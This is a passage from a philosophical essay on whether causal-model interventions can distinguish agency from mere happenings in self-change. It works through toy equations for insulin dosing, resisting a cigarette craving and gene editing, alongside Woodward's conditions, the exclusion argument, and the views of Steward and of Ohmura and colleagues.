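# Which interventions on oneself count as agency, and whether causal models can tell

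## What is the problem, and what is a causal intervention?

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to having things happen in or to one. Discussions of agency usually concern what agents do to the world around them, but people and other organisms also change themselves. A self-intervention is a change that a system makes to one of its own states, parts or mechanisms. Someone who resists the urge to smoke seems to be acting, and so, in a more modest way, does an organism that keeps its blood sugar steady. Editing one's own genome seems not to be agency, or not in the same way. What is the difference, and can we use causal models, which define exactly what it is to intervene on a variable, to state it?

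These verdicts are intuitions, and they become less certain when we ask who or what makes the change. Each case has a bodily reading, in which the body's own mechanisms make the change, and a tool reading, in which a person makes it with equipment.

Blood sugar regulation is one example. After a meal, glucose enters the blood, cells in the pancreas release the hormone insulin, and insulin brings the glucose back down. A person with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas makes little or no insulin, measures their glucose with a meter and injects insulin with a syringe. The injection is clearly an action, so on the tool reading the intuition of agency is strong. The intuition is much weaker for the pancreas, because people don't describe releasing insulin as something they did, and their bodies released it for millennia before anyone knew it existed. We may still think that the organism, if not the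 person, is doing something.

In the cigarette case, the intuition is strongest on the bodily reading, where someone wants to smoke and holds out. On the tool reading, she locks the packet in a drawer and gives a friend the key. Locking the drawer is also an action, but when the craving comes later, the lock prevents her from smoking, and it is less obvious that she is resisting anything.

Cells also alter their own DNA. Maturing immune cells cut and rejoin the genes for their antibodies, and cells of all kinds repair broken strands. No person does any of this, so the intuition that it isn't agency is strong. That intuition is weak when someone obtains gene editing, because she reads about the treatment, weighs the risks, signs the consent form and goes to the clinic. It then supports only the narrower claim that cutting the DNA is something the clinic's reagents do to her cells.

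The usual contrast puts blood sugar regulation and self-control on one side and changes to the genome on the other. This grouping depends partly on mixing two readings, because it compares what a pancreas does with what a gene-editing clinic does. Applying either reading consistently gives a different grouping. If we consider only interventions that use tools, then injecting insulin, locking away a temptation and booking gene-editing treatment are all plainly actions. If we consider only what the body does unaided, insulin release and DNA repair look much alike, and resisting a craving differs from both.

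### From an internal cause to a prior intention

Part of the problem is that "agency" has several meanings. In the broadest sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes, agency is nearly everywhere, because any two things in a causal relationship act on each other. Philosophers usually mean something far narrower, the performance of intentional actions. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, has set out four concepts of agency that cover most of the range between these two senses.

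Under the most minimal definition, a system is an agent if something inside it drives its behaviour. A rat is behaving when it moves its own paw towards a lever, but not when an experimenter moves the paw. Hearts and dividing cells are agents by this definition. The "intelligent agent" of AI textbooks must also be flexible, meaning that it senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response, as even a thermostat does. Economists' "rational agent" makes consistent choices, as if it were maximising some quantity, whatever goes on inside it. The most demanding kind is the intentional agent, whose behaviour expresses a prior intention and is caused by its beliefs, desires and intentions.

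Insulin release meets both the minimal and the flexible concepts of agency, but the pancreas meets them by itself, so neither concept gives a reason to attribute agency to the whole organism. DNA repair also meets both, because it is an internally driven response to damage. These weak concepts therefore give no basis for classifying blood sugar regulation and DNA repair differently. Resisting a cigarette is intentional, but smokers who are trying to quit may or may not choose consistently enough to meet the economist's concept of agency.

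The clinic case has the oddest result. Booking the treatment meets the maximal concept of agency because it expresses an intention, but the change in the DNA fails the minimal one because its immediate cause is reagents from outside. The results can differ because a self-intervention with tools has two parts, an act and the change it causes in oneself. But injecting insulin has the same two parts, and nobody hesitates to count it as agency. So the fact that the last cause comes from outside can't fully explain the intuition about the genome.

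Biologists often build self-change into the definition of agency. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023), a survey of the field, defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to "one's self and environment". Ball treats a definition by Sonia Sultan and colleagues as typical. In their definition, an agent contributes to its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. Insulin release fits that definition well, but so does a cell's work on its own DNA, which usually isn't counted as agency. Ball also quotes the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who hoped in her 1983 Nobel lecture that biologists would find out how much a cell knows of itself and how it uses this knowledge when challenged.

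Other definitions also consider the agent's relation to its environment. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency discusses, also use the term "minimal agency", but they require more than an internal cause. Their agent must maintain itself through its metabolism and adaptively regulate its coupling with the environment. Bacteria meet both conditions. The pancreas, which seemed to qualify under Sultan's definition, becomes a borderline case, because it is open to dispute whether releasing a hormone into one's own blood regulates a coupling with anything outside.

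In Quanta Magazine (2026), Okasha separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. In the same article, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objects to definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he thinks agency is not all-or-none.

### A small causal model

Causal models instead start from a definition of intervention. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and outside factors. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses the standard terms, "exogenous" for the outside factors and "endogenous" for the variables that the equations determine.

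Suppose a person with diabetes eats a meal containing *M* grams of carbohydrate and injects *I* units of insulin, and her blood glucose two hours later is *G* milligrams per decilitre. The coefficients below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- *M* = *U*<sub>M</sub>
- *I* = *M*/20 + *U*<sub>I</sub>
- *G* = 100 + 4*M* − 40*I* + *U*<sub>G</sub>

The *U* terms are the outside factors: what happened to be on the menu, slips in measuring the dose, exercise or illness. The last equation contains the two effects that matter most, meal to glucose and insulin to glucose. The equation for insulin describes a policy, a rule by which a system's behaviour depends on what it senses. Here the rule is one unit for every 20 grams. (A healthy pancreas responds mainly to glucose itself, which turns the model into a loop; the syringe keeps things simple.)

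Each equation stands for a separate mechanism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work is the main source of this framework, assumes that one can disrupt any mechanism and leave the others intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, on Pearl's view, an intervention removes a variable from the control of its old mechanism and sets its value directly. This is written do(*X* = *x*). To work out do(*I* = 3), one replaces the equation for insulin with *I* = 3. This removes the arrow from meal to insulin and leaves the equation for glucose unchanged.

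Setting *I* to 3 is different from observing that *I* is 3. Suppose that half of her meals contain 20 grams and half contain 60, and that the *U*s for dose and glucose are zero. After a small meal she takes one unit and her glucose reaches 140, and after a large meal she takes three units and it reaches 220. Anyone who saw only her insulin and glucose would find that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Now suppose someone else sets the dose without regard to the meal. Her glucose averages 220 under do(*I* = 1) and 140 under do(*I* = 3). More insulin now goes with lower glucose, because the dose no longer indicates how large the meal was.

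Observation and intervention yield the same distribution when one conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome (*Outcome-Aware Agents*, 2026). For example, if the dose for a large meal is occasionally five units by mistake, the glucose observed in those cases is 140, which is also what do(*I* = 5) gives for a large meal.

Pearl separates both kinds of question from counterfactual ones, which are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose that after a large meal and three units of insulin, her glucose was 230 instead of the expected 220. In the model, the extra 10 comes from *U*<sub>G</sub>, perhaps a cold coming on. To work out what her glucose would have been that evening with five units, we keep the extra 10, change the dose, and get 150.

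### Changing a mechanism

The operation do(*X* = *x*) replaces an equation with a constant. One can also replace it with a different equation, so that the variable still responds to its causes but in a new way. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call this a soft intervention; "mechanism change" is the more descriptive name. Suppose the woman's doctor tells her to take one unit for every 10 grams. The insulin equation becomes *I* = *M*/10, and her glucose is now 100 after both a small meal and a large one. No fixed dose could do that. Three units every time, for example, would leave her at 60 after the small meal, which is too low, and at 220 after the large one.

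Gene editing is also a mechanism change. An edit that made her tissues more responsive to insulin would raise the 40 in the glucose equation, say to 60. The same large meal and three units of insulin would then give a glucose level of 160 instead of 220.

An agent can act by changing an equation as well as by setting the value of a variable, so editing a genome isn't ruled out as agency just because it changes an equation. In the example of the doctor's advice, a patient who thinks over her dosing rule and adopts a better one has changed a mechanism, and she has acted in the fullest sense. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes much further. It works within integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness based on a system's causal power over itself, and it ties the growth of free will to "self-changing actions", which cause lasting change in the mechanisms and connectivity of the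 agent's own substrate. Its example is a person who decides to devote herself to medicine. By that standard, a freely chosen edit that reshaped the brain would be a very full exercise of agency, although an edit to the liver might not count, since the relevant substrate is the one that supports consciousness.

### What a causal criterion would have to do

The definition of do(*X* = *x*) makes no reference to agents, and an intervention can occur without anyone acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation points out that a natural process involving no living thing can be an intervention if it has the right causal history. Similarly, an insulin pump that jams and delivers three units whatever its owner eats comes close to implementing do(*I* = 3), though nobody has acted. An action can also fail to be an intervention. The woman who doses by the meal acts freely, but her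 dose depends on the meal, which also raises her glucose by a separate route, and the philosopher James Woodward's conditions on interventions rule this out. So if causal models can be used to identify agency, the do-operator alone is not enough.

A successful criterion would have to sort all six readings, since a rule that covers the pancreas but not the syringe addresses only half the problem. It may contradict an intuition if it explains why the intuition is appealing. If Mitchell is right that agency comes in degrees, it may rank the cases instead of dividing them.

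A criterion for agency needs a reason for sorting cases as it does. "The change wears off within a day" separates glucose and cravings from genomes quite well, but it doesn't explain why a change must wear off to be something the agent did. "The cause lies within" is more plausible, but it leaves open where within. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) describe the difficulty as one of distinguishing acts from mere happenings. We can trace a movement from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but no point along the way stands out as the place where the agent began it. They conclude that an act must start with an "internal intervention", because an external one only pushes the question back. Even someone who doubts their solution can accept that a criterion must explain how an act begins with the agent.

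The criterion must also be testable without assuming agency in advance. Some causal frameworks do assume it. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) treats the agent as an undefined primitive and assigns to each causal system a "Normative Agent" that decides which interventions take place. That is a reasonable way to study causal discovery, but it cannot show whether a pancreas is an agent, because the modeller decides what the agent is before seeing any data. *Biological agency*, a critique of recent work on the agency of organisms, argues that the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain that agency is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. A criterion that assumed organismal agency would give such critics no reason to change their minds.

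Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume which parts of a system are agents, and they propose a test that doesn't require knowing the decision-maker beforehand. The test is whether behaviour would change if its consequences changed. Even this test needs a specified procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the variables that stand for mechanisms. For a dosing rule, this is easy, because one can ask the patient to follow a different rule. It is much less clear what the procedure would be for a craving, or for whatever governs a cell's repair of its own DNA.

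## How can a system intervene on itself if interventions come from outside?

A self-intervention comes from the system it changes, while an intervention in a causal model comes from outside the usual causes of the variable it sets. Whether one event can be both depends on what "outside" has to mean. James Woodward has given the most detailed answer, and it doesn't mention the boundary of an organism.

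### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward defines an intervention on a variable *X* with respect to a second variable *Y*, because he wants to use interventions to say what it is for *X* to cause *Y*. Call whatever does the setting *J*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *J* has to meet four conditions:

- *J* is the only cause of *X*, so that *X* no longer depends on its previous causes.
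- *J* does not cause *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
- No cause of *J* affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
- *J* leaves every other cause of *Y* as it was, apart from those on the path from *J* through *X* to *Y*.

These conditions put *J* outside the ordinary causes of *X*, but *J* can be another part of the same body, so the conditions don't rule out self-intervention. However, an internal *J* rarely meets all four conditions, because the parts of a body affect each other in so many ways.

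Take the woman with type 1 diabetes again. Let *J* be her decision about the dose, *X* the insulin in her blood and *Y* her glucose two hours later. Her decision is nearly the only cause of *X*. In someone with a healthy pancreas it wouldn't be, because an injection would only add to the insulin already there.

Her decision may also affect her glucose by a route that bypasses the insulin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a drug trial in which the drug does nothing, but patients recover faster because someone has treated them. Researchers can keep patients from knowing who got the drug, but the woman knows what she decided. If the stress of injecting raised her glucose by 10 milligrams per decilitre, a unit of insulin that lowers it by 40 would seem to lower it by only 30. If she always walks after injecting, the walk changes another cause of her glucose, which violates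 the last condition.

She breaks the third condition on purpose, by dosing according to the meal. An intervention is intentional if its value depends on what would have happened to the target had the agent not acted. Almost any such intervention will break the condition too, because what would have happened depends on the target's other causes. Rolling a die to pick the dose would meet the condition and make a better experiment, but it would be a much worse treatment.

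Someone who resists a cigarette has trouble meeting the first condition, because her craving still pulls her towards smoking and so her effort is not the only cause of what she does. Her effort usually isn't a "soft" intervention either, a looser notion used by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines, who study causal inference. A soft intervention adds an outside influence to a variable and leaves its existing causes in place, as when an experiment gives people random amounts of money on top of their wages. The added influence must be uncorrelated with the existing causes, but a smoker's effort tends to grow with her craving. Locking the packet away comes closer to meeting the first condition, because once the key is gone, her craving no longer affects whether she smokes.

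Gene editing may come closest to meeting Woodward's conditions. The clinic's reagents cut the DNA at a chosen site whatever the cell was doing beforehand, and if they cut nowhere else, they disturb little besides the target gene. Yet gene editing seems the least like agency of these self-interventions, while resisting a craving seems the most like agency and meets the conditions badly. Woodward designed his conditions to isolate the effect of one variable on another, which an agent looking after herself usually has no reason to do, so this mismatch doesn't show a fault in the conditions.

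### A choice with causes

The operation do(*X* = *x*) cuts every arrow into *X*. But an agent's choice has causes, such as what she ate, what her doctor told her, and how tired she is. If choosing meant cutting the arrows from all of these, then probably no one has ever made a choice.

Pearl wrote that if a model includes the whole universe, interventions disappear, because "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". Likewise, in a model that included everything about a person, only her surroundings could intervene on her. The claim about the universe is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alexander Reutlinger, a philosopher of science, objects that we can imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of nature to work out what would follow.

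Reutlinger's reply treats an intervention as an operation on the equations that nothing has to carry out. We can then apply do(*X* = *x*) to any variable inside a person, but the operation doesn't specify who or what changed the variable. To ask whether the person did it, we need the other conception, which treats an intervention as an event in the causal order. We then have to ask whether choices are interventions of that kind.

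Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that causal decision theorists evaluate each option as if the agent brought it about by an intervention, and Pearl and others have endorsed the proposal. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argues that this is unnecessary. He tests the proposal on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent may take one opaque box, or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that she would take it alone. Otherwise it is empty.

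Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because his evidence about her disposition is imperfect. A causal model of this case contains no outside factor that could set her choice independently of her disposition, so an intervention in the technical sense isn't available. Yet she still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a will free from prior causes.

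An intervention on what an agent does can also fail to be an exercise of her agency. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they count as interventions on what she does. But she has no control over them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires. Similarly, if a random twitch kept a smoker's hand away from the packet, we wouldn't say that she had resisted the urge to smoke.

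Even so, an agent may have a good reason to treat its own actions as interventions when it updates its beliefs. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Ortega has argued that otherwise it will mistake its actions for evidence. For example, an insulin pump's software might have a record of the woman's past doses, in which three units always went with a 60-gram meal and one unit with a 20-gram meal. One evening the pump has no information about the meal and delivers three units as a guess. If the software treats this dose like the ones in the record, it will infer that the meal was large, predict a glucose level of 220 and deliver more insulin. But if the meal was in fact small, the three units are already taking her down to 60, and more could be dangerous. If the software instead treats the dose as do(*I* = 3), it will correctly keep the probability of each meal size at one half.

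This is a rule about inference, and it doesn't require the dose to be uncaused. The software's guess had causes inside the pump, but none of them carried information about the meal. People are in a worse position because they often don't know what went into their own choices. A smoker who finds herself lighting up after a month without cigarettes may learn something about how strong her craving was. If she treated the act as an intervention, she would discard that information.

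The rule also leaves some spurious inferences in place. Schwarz, drawing on work by Reuben Stern, describes an agent who is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that some common cause produces both. She is undecided between two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she intervenes to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9; on the second, both are 0.1. Before acting, she gives cancer a probability of 0.5. Learning that she has intervened to smoke raises her probability for the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so her probability of cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This gives her a reason not to smoke, even though she is still certain that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

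Stern's remedy is to calculate the consequences separately under each hypothesis, then average them using the probabilities the agent assigned before acting. The answer is then 0.5 whatever she does. Schwarz thinks that once the hypotheses are detailed enough, the calculation works without any interventions at all. If he is right, even a theory of how agents should choose can do without the do-operator, so the operator is unlikely to be what separates choosing from everything else that happens in a person.

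### Unrolling the loop

Blood sugar regulation raises a further puzzle. Glucose affects insulin and insulin affects glucose, so in a diagram without times the arrows form a loop, and glucose seems to be acting on itself. The usual way out is to give each variable a time. Suppose that, in a healthy person, insulin and glucose obey these equations, where each step lasts perhaps half an hour and the numbers are again invented:

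- *I*<sub>t</sub> = (*G*<sub>t</sub> − 100)/80
- *G*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*<sub>t</sub> − 40*I*<sub>t</sub>

If glucose starts at 220, the pancreas releases 1.5 units and glucose falls to 160. The pancreas then releases 0.75 units, and glucose falls to 130, then 115, and so on towards 100. The loop has become a chain that runs forward in time. The glucose level at noon helps determine the level at half past twelve, but these are different variables, so no variable causes itself.

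The earlier state does not count as intervening on the later one. It is the only cause of the insulin in this model, as Woodward requires, but it also affects later glucose by a route that bypasses the insulin, which he rules out. With no insulin, a level of 220 would stay at 220. So unrolling removes the paradox without making the pancreas a source of interventions.

Some earlier states of a system are better candidates for interventions on its later states. Suppose a smoker locks up her cigarettes at noon. The variable she sets is whether she smokes that evening, and the lock settles this however strong her craving turns out to be. If the effect being studied is how badly she coughs the next morning, her reason for locking up the cigarettes matters. If she did it because she smoked heavily the day before, that smoking could also be making her cough, and Woodward's third condition fails.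 If she did it because she happened to read an article about lung disease, the condition may hold. In that case, she has intervened at noon on her own behavior that evening, in the full technical sense.

Unrolling doesn't give a starting point, because her decision at noon had causes in the morning, and the chain of causes goes back to before her birth.

### Can a whole act on its own parts?

Adding times to a causal model separates an earlier state from a later one, but not a whole from the parts that make it up at the same moment. When we say that a person calmed herself down or that an organism controls its cells, we seem to be saying that the whole did something to its parts. It is hard to see how anyone could intervene on the whole without already having changed the parts.

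Philosophers state this in terms of supervenience. A higher-level state supervenes on a lower-level one if the first can't change without some change in the second. An example is the average firing rate of two neurons. If one fires 10 times a second and the other 30 times, the average is 20, and the only way to raise it to 25 is to make at least one of them fire faster. Suppose that a muscle responds only to the second neuron. Speeding up either neuron by 10 firings a second raises the average to 25, but the muscle contracts harder only if we speed up the second. Setting the average to 25 could mean either change.

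Michael Baumgartner, one of several philosophers Ohmura and colleagues cite on this point, argued from supervenience and Woodward's own conditions against interventions on higher-level variables. Let *X* be a smoker's resolve, *P* the brain state on which it supervenes, and *Y* whether her hand stays away from the packet.

1. Anything that changes *X* must also change *P*, because the resolve can't change without a change in the brain.
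2. *P* is a cause of *Y*.
3. *P* makes up *X* and is not an effect of it, so the route through *P* to *Y* bypasses *X*.
4. Whatever changes *X* therefore breaks the condition that it must not reach *Y* by another route, and also the condition that it must leave *Y*'s other causes alone.

So no intervention on her resolve with respect to her hand is possible. If causes are things we could intervene on, her resolve doesn't cause her hand to stay put, and only her brain state does. This is the exclusion argument. If it succeeds, it undermines our usual explanations of self-control, which appeal to what people want and decide.

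Woodward replied in 2015 by amending the conditions so that an intervention on *X* may also change whatever *X* supervenes on, and a route through that lower-level state no longer counts as a bypass. According to Ohmura and colleagues, Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that one shouldn't relax the conditions merely to make room for higher-level causes. The worry is that the amended test would give the same result if the resolve did nothing and only accompanied the brain state that produced the effect.

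This is a fair objection to using the test as proof that the mind has causal powers of its own. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the strict conditions, because they exclude too much. The concentration of insulin in the blood supervenes on where the individual molecules are, so nobody can change the concentration while leaving every molecule in place. Under the strict conditions, then, injecting three units of insulin isn't an intervention on its concentration either. If the exclusion argument shows that a smoker's resolve has no effects, it shows the same of insulin concentration, so it can't explain why one self-intervention should count as agency and another shouldn't.

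The amended conditions still require that *Y* not be part of *X*. If *X* is the state of a whole brain and *Y* is the state of one neuron in it at the same time, changing *X* may change *Y*, but only because *Y* is part of *X*, just as changing a sentence may change one of its words. One way to avoid this problem is to let the whole at one time affect its parts at a later time. The other is to say that one part, rather than the whole, acts on another part, as when the pancreas acts on the blood, one set of neurons acts on another, or enzymes act on DNA.

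The part-on-part reading fits Woodward's original conditions much better. Geneticists already rely on it when they study backup genes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one gene complex produces a trait, and if it fails, a second, normally silent complex switches on and produces the same trait. An experimenter who disables only the first sees no change. To find out what the first does, she keeps the second silent and then varies the first. When the backup switches on, the organism seems to intervene on itself, compensating for damage by changing the activity of its own genes. A model of the parts describes this completely, but the organism no longer appears in the model.

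### Does "the organism did it" mean anything?

Some biologists readily accept that consequence. In a 2024 critique of organismal agency in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that talk of whole organisms causing their own processes is either untestable or a loose way of asking an ordinary question about which mechanisms matter and at what scale.

Their case rests on what experimenters can do. To test whether a whole yeast cell, rather than one of its parts, causes some process inside it, experimenters would have to disturb the whole cell without disturbing any part, which is impossible. Interventions on an entire cell, such as destroying, moving or squeezing it, have unspecific effects on everything inside. They can learn much more by changing a particular protein, or a property such as temperature or acidity, but those experiments test the effects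 of that part or property rather than of the whole cell.

Closer study often shows that a part is responsible for what the whole seems to do. A small population of oscillating neurons in the brain largely controls a mammal's daily rhythm, for example, though the rhythm looks like something the whole animal does. DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether that makes the rhythm self-determined or externally determined, and they see no clear answer. They don't object to higher-level causes in themselves. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes the channels in it, and the channels in turn alter the voltage. DiFrisco and Gawne regard this influence of the cell on its proteins as ordinary mechanism, and say that attributing agency to the voltage would add nothing.

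They don't discuss resisting temptation, regulating blood sugar or editing one's genome, and they come closest to self-intervention in a remark about medical patients. It makes sense to say that patients should participate in their own treatment, because the treatment is distinct from the patient, who has some choice about it. It makes much less sense to say that an organism participates in its own development, since it has no way to stay out. If we apply this contrast to the genome, a person who books gene editing is participating in something, but a cell that repairs its own DNA is not. By this standard, genome editing is one of the clearest cases of self-intervention, although intuition usually treats it as the exception.

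Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that DiFrisco and Gawne's critique rests on a category error. They treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism or natural selection, he says, when it is a phenomenon that those explanations should cover. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, but nobody concludes from this that photosynthesis doesn't exist. Similarly, natural selection gave animals hunger, but this doesn't tell us how the brain represents hunger or what an animal will do about it.

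The two sides disagree less about wholes and parts than they seem to. Ball agrees that downward causation is mechanistic and that biologists can study coordinated behaviour one mechanism at a time. He adds that a part can act "for" the whole. Selection works on whole organisms, and a circuit in an insect's brain that steers its flight depends on other organs to supply information and carry out the movement. In this sense, the pancreas can be said to release insulin on the organism's behalf.

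But it gives the same sense to DNA repair. Ball uses the correction of DNA copying errors as evidence that biology is full of goals, because an error must miss some goal. So his reply may support the view that organisms have agency, but it can't explain why regulating glucose should seem more like agency than maintaining the genome.

DiFrisco and Gawne's argument also has a limit. One cannot disturb a whole without disturbing its parts, but one can disturb the connections between parts, for example by cutting a nerve or blocking a hormone's receptors while leaving the organs at both ends intact. If glucose then drifts, the way the parts were connected was making a difference. They would presumably, and rightly, call this an ordinary question about mechanisms. But it is also a question about how an organism is organised, and that organisation is the starting point for theories of biological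 autonomy, which identify the self with a network of parts that maintain one another.

### Action as control from above

*Action as Downward Causation* (Steward 2017) defends the whole much more boldly. Steward turns the regress from muscles back through the motor cortex into a dilemma. When I raise my arm, either I also bring about the firing of the neurons, or the firing is part of my raising it. If I bring it about, the same question arises about the neural activity that led to it, and only an input from an immaterial self can stop the series. If the firing is part of the action, no immaterial self is needed, but it begins to look as if my neurons are doing everything and I am merely the place where it happens.

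Steward rejects the immaterial self and takes the second option. She thinks the animal's contribution is top-down control, which the whole animal exercises over some of its parts while they work, rather than something that comes before the neural processes and sets them off. If she is right, looking for an initial self-intervention is the wrong way to look for the agent.

To explain how a whole can control what it consists of, Steward borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry. When a wheel rolls downhill, its shape carries every molecule in it along a particular path. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's standard objection to such cases, which is related to the exclusion argument, is that the molecules and their bonds produce the shape, so we can attribute to them everything the shape seems to do. Steward answers that molecules don't arrange themselves into wheels. A wheelwright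 had to bring the right materials and tools together and use them in the right order, and she doubts that anyone could explain this coincidence by describing molecules alone. Even in a boulder worn smooth by the sea, the present arrangement of molecules depends partly on the boulder's earlier shape and the shape of the cliffs it struck.

These examples give Steward less support than she needs. The wheelwright explains how the molecules came to form a wheel, but he is separate from the wheel and existed before it, and Kim could say he is an arrangement of molecules too. The boulder's shape at one time affects its parts at a later time, but an unrolled model already allows that kind of influence. Steward herself says the boulder shows only a very limited kind of downward causation and doesn't count against determinism.

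Steward puts more weight on living things, in which cells belong to tissues, tissues to organs and organs to systems, and each level constrains the one below. A swimmer can leave much of her stroke and breathing to habit, but she also has to turn at the wall, overtake a slower swimmer, and get out if the fire alarm goes off. Evolution couldn't supply an instinct for every such event, she suggests, so it produced animals with the discretion to coordinate their own subsystems on the spot, and action begins with that discretion.

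Insulin release and DNA repair both seem to be mechanisms that can run without discretion, while injecting insulin, locking the drawer, holding out against a craving and booking gene editing all involve it. This grouping is reasonable and has a rationale, which most of the simple criteria lack. It also drops the usual contrast between blood sugar and the genome.

But Steward's discretion requires more than flexible coordination. She holds that an agent, when it acts, settles something that the past and the laws of nature had left open. A hungry cat may be bound to eat, but she thinks that if the past had already fixed every movement of its jaw, the cat would be a machine and not an agent. Schwarz's fully determined chooser is a counterexample, if one accepts that it really chooses. Both agree that mere randomness does not help. Steward objects that if chance came between desire and movement,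 as some theories propose, the agent would have to wait and see what she did.

It would also be hard to decide between them using a causal model. One can add an outside factor to the equation for a cat's jaw movements to represent whatever the listed causes do not determine. But the factor looks the same in the equation whether it stands for the cat's discretion, a random twitch, or ordinary causes the modeller left out.

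### Rules that change the equations below

Steward offers no equations. Ohmura and colleagues do, and they aim to show how something at a higher level could start an action without breaking any physical law. They first prove a short result about when a higher level is idle. Let *x* be the lower-level state, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, let *v* be everything else that matters at that level, and let *X* be a higher-level state that supervenes on *x*, so that *X* = *b*(*x*) for some function *b*. Now suppose that the next lower-level state depends on *X* as well:

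*x*<sub>t+1</sub>, *v*<sub>t+1</sub> = *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *v*<sub>t</sub>, *X*<sub>t</sub>)

Since *X*<sub>t</sub> is *b*(*x*<sub>t</sub>), we can substitute it and get an equation in *x* and *v* alone, without the higher level. (The published version also gives *X* an input, which doesn't affect the argument.) In their terms, the higher level is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the lower level and has no effect of its own.

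To avoid this result, they add a rule for how the higher-level states ought to be related, and this rule does not supervene on *x*. In their model the higher-level states are functions, and the rule is an equation between combinations of them. The mismatch between the two sides is an error, and the lower level adjusts itself to reduce it, as in feedback control.

In a toy version, one function, *X*, multiplies its input by *a*, and another, *Y*, adds *b* to its input. The lower-level quantities are the numbers *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and the input is 1. The first rule is that applying *X* twice should give the same result as applying *Y* once. Both give 4, so the error is zero and the feedback leaves *a* and *b* alone. The rule then changes, while *a* and *b* are still 2 and 3, to require that *X* and *Y* give the same result in either order. Adding first and then multiplying gives 8, while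 multiplying first and then adding gives 5, so the error is now 3. Only then does the feedback begin to adjust *a* and *b*, perhaps by moving *a* towards 1.

A second law, *P*, takes the current rule and some further inputs and produces the next rule. The lower level changes continuously, while the rules change in discrete jumps. Ohmura and colleagues identify *P* with the "I" that initiates an act. Without *P*, the rule never changes, the error depends only on the lower level, and the higher level is idle again.

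This suggests we can also sort the cases by whether a system changes its own rule. A pancreas that always pushes glucose towards the same level follows a fixed rule, so it wouldn't have agency in this strong sense. Someone who decides to quit smoking has changed the rule that her behaviour is supposed to satisfy. Gene editing resembles changing *a* or *b* from outside, while deciding to have it resembles changing the rule.

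In a way, the model gets around the exclusion argument. One can change the rule without directly changing *x*, and the change reaches *x* only through the error, so Woodward's original conditions can hold. But this works because the rule isn't a higher-level state of *x*. If a brain works like this, it has to store the rule somewhere, presumably in other neurons. Once we include those neurons in the lower-level description, the rule supervenes on them, and we can substitute it away just as we did with *X*. Ohmura and colleagues would answer that physical laws can be complete without the lower level being complete by itself. Still, their model looks a lot like one part of a brain setting the target for another part.

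They end the regress only by deciding to call one law in the system the agent. They can say that a change of rule started the intervention, and that *P*, which belongs to the system, changed the rule. But *P* works on the previous rule and on earlier inputs, and they say themselves that the "I" responds to present and past experience. So each change of rule has an earlier cause, and the series runs back as it did in the unrolled model. They also don't explain where *P* comes from.

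A timer shows that that decision achieves little. Suppose the toy model contains a timer that switches it back and forth between the two rules every hour. The timer meets the formal requirements for *P* because it is inside the system, follows its own discrete law, doesn't depend on *a* or *b*, and starts every change in them. Yet hardly anyone would call it an "I". Ohmura and colleagues concede that it isn't yet clear how a system settles on "meaningful" goals, and a timer has none. The timer lacks any sensitivity to whether its switching helps or harms the system, and an earlier or more internal starting point wouldn't provide it.

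## Is regulating blood sugar something the organism does?

The timer in the toy model switches its rule every hour, whether or not the last switch helped. A pancreas, by contrast, adjusts how much insulin it releases according to the effects of the insulin it released earlier. This kind of control is the obvious candidate for agency inside a body, and blood sugar regulation is the textbook example.

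*Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020) traces how the body regulates blood sugar, mainly through two hormones, insulin and glucagon. After a meal, glucose enters the beta-cells of the pancreas, which use it to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. The extra ATP closes potassium channels in the cell membrane. The resulting change in voltage across the membrane opens calcium channels, and the cell releases stored packets of insulin into the blood. Insulin brings more glucose transporters to the surface of muscle and fat cells, and it makes several tissues, including the liver, store glucose as glycogen. When glucose runs low, the neighbouring alpha-cells release glucagon, which makes the liver turn glycogen back into glucose and build new glucose from other materials, such as amino acids. Both hormones are always in the blood, in varying amounts.

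### A loop that halves the error

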